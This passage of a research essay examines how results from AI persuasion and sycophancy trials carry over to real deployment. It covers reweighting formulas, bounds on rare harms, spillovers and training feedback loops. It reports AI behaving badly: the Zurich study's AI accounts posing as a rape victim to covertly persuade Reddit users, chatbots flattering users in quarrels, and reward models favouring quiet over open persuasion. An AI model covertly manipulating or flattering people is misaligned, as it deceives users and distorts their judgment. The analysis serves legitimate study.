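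The study's most striking claim, reported in a draft, was that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The design could not support this claim, which weakens the defence that the subject was important. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* explains that the study measured persuasion by an award that users give to comments that change their minds. People on the forum choose which posts to answer, so the human comments were not a randomly assigned comparison. The award is also a public courtesy to someone who has made a good case, and it doesn't show what the user believed a week later.

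Hidden persuasion can be studied with consent. Velez and colleagues did this by warning participants about persuasive information without saying what it would be about or who would receive it. This approach can't reproduce an encounter between strangers on a public forum. But the Zurich team could have asked the moderators, who told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand. One reader of the Retraction Watch article suggested asking a forum's members in advance whether they would accept deceptive posts for research, without telling them when or on what subject.

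The false identities also did harm that consent from individual users would not have prevented. A forum for changing one's mind depends on people believing that they are talking to one another, and its readers now have more reason to doubt that. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the experiment unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, but they argue for experiments that are open about what they do. If universities respond by avoiding field experiments, companies will be almost the only ones running them.

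OpenAI's published account of its A/B tests doesn't describe asking users for consent either. A reasonable defence is that the users had chosen the product, the company could have released the update to everybody without a test, and trying it on a few people first exposes fewer of them to a mistake. This defence works only if the test is designed to detect harm, and the April 2025 test mainly measured approval. The optional early phase that OpenAI promised would make consent easier to obtain. Volunteers differ from other users, but a company could still randomly assign versions among them and ask about their friendships, sleep and decisions, which login records don't show.

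## Predicting effects in deployment from trial results

People who volunteer to try a new model early aren't a random sample of its users, and neither are people who take paid surveys. To predict how a model will affect everyone who uses it, researchers have to adapt a trial's result to other people, and often to other models and settings, a step statisticians call transport.

### Reweighting the groups in a trial

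The simplest method divides participants into groups, estimates the effect in each group, and averages those effects according to how common each group is among real users:

τ* = Σ s*_g · τ_g

Here τ_g is the effect on group g in the trial, s*_g is the group's share of real users, and τ* is the predicted average effect in deployment. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) illustrate the formula with a treatment tested in Los Angeles and intended for New York, where people are older on average. They weight the effect measured at each age in Los Angeles by the share of New Yorkers who are that age.

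The average effect can change a great deal with the mix of people, even if the effect on each kind of person stays the same. In the invented table of eight people used earlier to explain potential outcomes, lonely people spent 2.5 more hours a week with friends when given a warm chatbot rather than a plain one, and everyone else spent half an hour less.

| Group | Effect of the warm chatbot | Share of the trial | Share of real users |
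|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | +2.5 hours | 50% | 10% |
| Not lonely | −0.5 hours | 50% | 90% |
| Average effect | | +1.0 hours | −0.2 hours |

The trial correctly finds a benefit of one hour, but giving the same chatbot to all of the product's users would reduce their average time with friends by 12 minutes a week.

The calculation assumes that lonely people who join a trial respond as other lonely users would. Deaton and Cartwright stress in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* that researchers must justify extending an estimate even to the population their sample came from.

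The trial also needs a reasonable number of people from every important group. Suppose each arm has 1,000 people, of whom 20 are lonely. The standard error of the unweighted average effect is about 0.045 SD. If 30% of real users are lonely, reweighting the trial to match raises the standard error to about 0.10 SD, because the 20 lonely people in each arm then carry 30% of the weight.

To choose the groups, researchers need some understanding of why people respond differently. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers know people's language skills but not their ages, and only age affects the response. If New Yorkers acquire the same skills at a younger age, weighting by language skill would give the wrong answer. Weighting by hours spent chatting could mislead in the same way if heavy use comes mostly from loneliness among participants but from programming jobs among real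 users.

The groups should also be defined by something researchers measured before the conversation. Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. But participants judged the adviser after reading its reply, and its agreement may have made it seem objective. The finding therefore doesn't justify predicting a larger effect in a public that considers AI objective.

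Even with suitable groups, researchers have to choose the effect that fits the planned use. In the field experiment on universal basic income, the chatbot always argued against the person's own view. Velez and colleagues report that one openly persuasive conversation moved the policy's supporters by 0.42 SD and its opponents by 0.22 SD. A company promoting basic income would want to persuade opponents, so 0.22 is a better guide for that purpose than the overall 0.36. The comparison between supporters and opponents was unplanned, and the two groups heard different arguments, so it doesn't show that supporters are easier to persuade in general.

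### How many users have the conversation

Many real users will never have the conversation that the trial gave to everyone in one of its arms. If e_g is the share of group g who have it, and it affects nobody else, the prediction becomes

τ* = Σ s*_g · e_g · τ_g

In the same field experiment, the open conversation shifted a hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points. If 5% of users had such a conversation and responded the same way, the vote among all users would shift by 0.05 × 21 ≈ 1 point.

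Figures on what people discuss usually count conversations rather than people, so they don't directly give the 5%. Velez and colleagues cite data for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. Suppose every user has 20 conversations a week. If the election conversations are spread evenly across users, about 10% of users have at least one that week. If they come only from people who devote a tenth of their conversations to elections, those people are about 5% of users, and roughly 4.5% of all users have at least one election conversation that week.

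Most of these conversations would not resemble the one in the trial. Only about 0.01% of conversations asked for a voting recommendation, and someone who asks where to vote is looking for practical information rather than an argument. Velez and colleagues add that people who raise politics are probably the most politically engaged, whose views are hardest to change. If their views changed half as much as those of the trial's participants, the predicted shift would be half a point instead of one.

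Campaigns that contact voters directly face a tighter limit. Tadepalli reports that when one campaign used chatbots to text voters before the 2026 midterm elections, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 21 points, the shift among targeted voters would have been about 0.36 points. If only those who stayed for an hour or more had moved that much, the shift would have been 0.04 to 0.07 points.

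This arithmetic works differently for a property such as sycophancy, which can affect a reply on any subject. Averaged over all users, an effect of one point on everyone is about as large as an effect of 21 points on 5% of them. A small effect of flattery in a trial may therefore matter more in deployment than a large effect of political argument.

### Choice, competing information and culture

Outside a trial, people choose their own model. In the invented table, lonely people would choose the warm chatbot and the others the plain one. If a company offers both and 10% of its users are lonely, adding the warm version has an average effect of 0.1 × 2.5 = +0.25 hours, whereas giving it to everyone would change the average by −0.2 hours. To prepare for this difference, researchers can ask participants which version they would choose, assign versions at random anyway, and estimate the effect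 separately for those who prefer each version.

People's choice of when to use AI could also worsen its effects, if they turn to it for the decisions in which it distorts their judgment most. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by asking people, before they made a decision, how much they wanted to use AI for it. They found no evidence that people wanted AI more for tasks in which it did less to bring opposing camps together. This is reassuring for decisions about savings and taxes, but someone in a quarrel may look for an adviser who will take their side, and try another if the first does not.

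Participants in a persuasion trial usually hear one side and then answer questions. Outside the trial, they also hear from friends, newspapers and opponents. Suppose one campaign's chatbot talks to 5% of voters and its rival's talks to 4%, and each moves the people it talks to by 21 points. If the two effects simply subtract, the net shift across all voters is 0.21 points, compared with 1.05 from the first campaign alone. To test whether they do, researchers would have to let some participants talk to both chatbots, in random order.

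Reweighting can't account for groups that the trial left out. Cheng and colleagues recruited only Americans, and they warn that their results may not hold where social norms differ. An apology could mean something different in a culture where relatives usually settle quarrels for people. Trials in several countries, such as the one Akbulut and colleagues ran in Britain, the United States and India, at least let researchers check whether effects vary between those countries.

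According to Pearl and Bareinboim, researchers tend to list threats of this kind instead of stating the assumptions under which a result would carry over, because explicit assumptions attract criticism. For example, researchers might list as a threat that their participants were American. They could instead state the assumption that Americans and Indians who are equally used to direct criticism respond equally to flattery, which a second trial could prove wrong.

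### Models that change

Many of the trials used GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, which are now old. In *Knowledge Decays*, Munger (2019) uses the term "temporal validity" for whether a finding still holds later, and argues that findings can go out of date quickly when what they describe keeps changing. Chatbots are an extreme case because a company can replace one overnight.

Sycophancy has not clearly risen or fallen in newer models, though competition for users could raise it and companies' attempts to fix it could lower it. Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend among the 102 models they compared with their own chatbot. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gave three generations of Google's Gemini average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48. The middle generation was clearly more sycophantic than the other two, though by a modest amount, and the first and last were indistinguishable.

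How sycophantic a model appears depends on which kind of sycophancy researchers test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran an established set of sycophancy tests on several newer models. GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave sycophantic answers between 0% and 6.7% of the time, so the tests could hardly detect any improvement. But on ten posts from a Reddit forum where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the writer's framing half of the time when it reasoned in the ordinary way. Ten posts are far too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that a good score on the older tests is a poor guide to how a model handles a quarrel.

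If researchers know how strongly an outcome depends on a behaviour, they can measure that behaviour in a new model and predict the outcome without repeating the trial. Conlon and Schwardmann offer some support for this approach. In their experiment, AI brought people together less on tasks where its first reply supported the user's leaning more. They suggest that models with similar levels of sycophancy would therefore have similar effects. But they found the relationship by comparing tasks, and two models that support the user equally often may differ in how well they argue or how much users trust them. Testing a few new models on people would show how accurate the predictions are.

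### Harms too rare for a trial to see

An average can be close to zero while a few people suffer badly. If a harm strikes a share p of users, the chance that none of n randomly chosen participants suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a trial that found no cases:

p ≈ 3 / n

The four-week trial of warm and cold models by Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 participants. If a trial of that size found no cases of some harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 2,028 ≈ 0.15%. ChatGPT had reached 1 billion weekly users by 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann, so finding no cases in the trial would be consistent with harm to anywhere from zero to about 1.5 million of them.

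Even the largest set of experiments described here, with 76,977 participants, could rule out only harms that affect more than about 0.004% of people, or 39,000 per billion. The participants had short conversations about politics, so this limit would not apply to harms that take months to develop.

The formula assumes that participants resemble users, which is doubtful for the people most at risk. Suppose 1% of users are vulnerable to delusions, and a chatbot seriously harms one in 20 of them. It would then harm 0.05% of all users, or 500,000 people per billion. A trial of 2,028 randomly chosen users would include about 20 vulnerable people, and there would be about a 36% chance that none of them was seriously harmed. If researchers screened out vulnerable people for their own safety, or if such people never signed up, a trial of any size would miss this harm.

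Recruiting people at risk requires far fewer participants than enlarging a general trial. If researchers followed 300 vulnerable people, with clinical support, and found no cases, they could rule out rates above 1% in that group. If vulnerable people make up 1% of users, that would mean at most about 100,000 of them harmed per billion users. A general trial would need 30,000 people to establish the same limit. Ethics committees would reasonably object to giving vulnerable people a model that researchers expect to harm them. A trial could instead compare an existing product with a version designed to be safer.

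### Effects on people who never used the model

The trials measure effects on users but not on the people they quarrel with. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the people who might have received an apology did not take part. If flattery made 7 in 100 users withhold an apology they would otherwise have made, the results would not include any harm to the 7 people who went without one.

Effects can also grow when more people use a model. In another invented example, the chance that two friends make up after a quarrel depends on how many of them consult a flattering chatbot.

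| Who consults the chatbot | Chance that they make up |
|---|---|
| Neither friend | 60% |
| One friend | 50% |
| Both friends | 25% |

A trial that gives the chatbot to one friend in each pair, when the other doesn't use one, finds that it reduces the chance by 10 points. Doubling this to allow for both friends suggests a reduction of 20 points, but the true figure is 35, because giving the chatbot to the second friend reduces the chance by another 25. If half of all people already use such a chatbot, giving it to one more person reduces the chance by 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 25 = 17.5 points on average. The original trial was correct, but it measured the chatbot's effect when few people had one.

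Spillovers could go the other way too. A user who gets good advice may pass it on, and a friend who hasn't used the chatbot may talk the user out of bad advice. To measure such effects, researchers can randomly assign whole friendship groups, schools or towns instead of individuals, vary the share of people in each who get the model, and survey everyone, including people who don't use it. These trials are expensive because adding people within a town improves precision much less than adding towns.

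### User preferences and later training

The model usually stays the same throughout a trial, but in deployment people's reactions can affect the next model, which then affects people's reactions. Cheng and colleagues argue that training on immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more inclined to please.

How far such a loop would go depends on whether use changes what people want. Suppose a model sides with the user in 60% of disputes, users would like 70%, and each update closes half of the gap:

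sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + 0.5 (p − sₜ)

Here s is the share of disputes in which the model agrees with the user, and p is the share in which users would like it to agree. Agreement rises to 65%, then 67.5%, and settles at 70%. If people get used to agreement, so that p rises by half a point for every point that s rises above 60%, both climb until they meet at 80%. If p rose by a full point instead, the model would keep moving towards total agreement.

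Existing trials don't measure this response. Researchers could measure it by giving people either a flattering or a neutral model for several weeks, then having everyone compare the same pairs of answers, as raters do in preference training. If people who had used the flattering model chose the more agreeable answer more often, that would be direct evidence that using a model changes the feedback developers collect.

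So far there is more reason to expect the loop to level off than to keep growing. Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for more sycophancy than the default chatbot offered. Yang and colleagues, whose open models were mostly sycophantic before preference training, put more of the responsibility on developers, who choose the example answers for supervised fine-tuning. User preferences could still influence that stage if developers choose examples that users liked, or have an earlier model write them.

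Preference training may discourage some kinds of influence. Velez and colleagues generated new replies to 437 opening messages from users of the quietly persuasive chatbot, with instructions to persuade openly. A reward model, which predicts what people will like, scored the quietly persuasive replies 0.41 SD higher than the open ones. Training on such scores would make a model less likely to argue openly. It would do less to stop a developer from inserting a quiet argument, and it might well reward flattery.

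### Whether trials overstate or understate the effects

Tadepalli calls the conditions in persuasion experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have agreed to pay attention to a chatbot, they treat it as a trusted source, and their willingness to take part suggests they don't hold their views very strongly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that winning someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

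Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 by traditional methods. At those rates, $1 million would persuade 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000. That saving is worthwhile for a campaign, but much smaller than the difference in cost between hiring canvassers and running a chatbot.

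Having to win attention limits campaigns more than AI companies, because the companies' users have already opened the app. Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot this advantage and still found only a small effect. Their experiment is the best evidence that trials overstate political persuasion, because it measured both the open conversation and the quieter alternative in the same group of people.

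Tadepalli's evidence from the 2026 midterms is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and then did worse than the polls had predicted. But these were videos, so the election result is weak evidence about persuasion through conversation, and no one knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Tadepalli also points out that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread, but the report would not have included an operation that persuaded people without being noticed.

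Others think the trials may understate what AI can do. Cheng and colleagues designed their experiments to keep risks to participants low, and warn that "real-world impacts could be far more severe", because commercial models also endorse much more harmful actions than those tested in the experiments. This is a good reason to worry about the consequences when a chatbot does influence someone, but it doesn't show that flattery changes people's minds more when the stakes are high. Someone thinking of forging a signature might seize on the chatbot's encouragement, or might know that forgery is wrong and ignore it.

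Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, adds that researchers often test older models and can't ethically let them lie as a real manipulator would. Contractors working for OpenAI rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones, while the AI accounts that Zurich researchers secretly ran on Reddit reached the 98th. These figures aren't comparable, because the first is based on contractors' ratings and the second on awards from Reddit users, but the accounts' false identities, which included a rape victim, may explain part of the gap. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues described earlier, telling a model to make information up did not make it more persuasive, though inventing facts is different from assuming a false identity.

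Despite these points, Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch also doubts that Hackenburg and colleagues' fundraising result will carry over to ordinary donations, because each participant could give only part of a small bonus.

The objection about forced attention applies much less to personal advice, which people seek out, than to political arguments they didn't ask for. Trials may well therefore overstate the political effects of AI and understate its effects on relationships or on vulnerable people. There is now a direct test for political persuasion, but nobody has yet compared a trial's prediction about personal advice with what happened among ordinary users.

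Several experiments could help to settle the matter:

| Experiment | Result suggesting that trials overstate | Result suggesting that trials understate |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a chatbot to a random half of a group, without paying anyone to use it | Few people use it, and the two halves end up alike | The halves differ by more than the trial and the number of users would predict |
| Randomly assign people to a day, a month or six months of use | The effect fades | The effect grows |
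| Test the same model on decisions with low and high stakes | People ignore it when the stakes are high | It sways them more when the stakes are high |
| Recruit vulnerable people as well as others, with clinical support | Both groups respond alike | Vulnerable people respond much more |

Cartwright and Deaton, in *The Limitations of Randomised Controlled Trials*, argue that researchers have a better chance of applying a result elsewhere if they plan for this when designing the experiment, by studying the factors likely to differ there. They also warn that a rigorous trial does nothing to support a policy if only a loose claim that the settings are similar connects the two.

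A company could test that link. Before releasing a new model, it would publish a prediction based on a trial, weighted by the kinds of people who use its product and how often they raise the relevant subjects. It would release the model first in a randomly chosen half of cities and survey people in every city, including people who don't use the model. If the company predicted that 2% fewer people would apologise after a quarrel and the surveys showed 6% fewer, it would know that the trial hadn't captured the full effect, and could still stop the release in the remaining cities.
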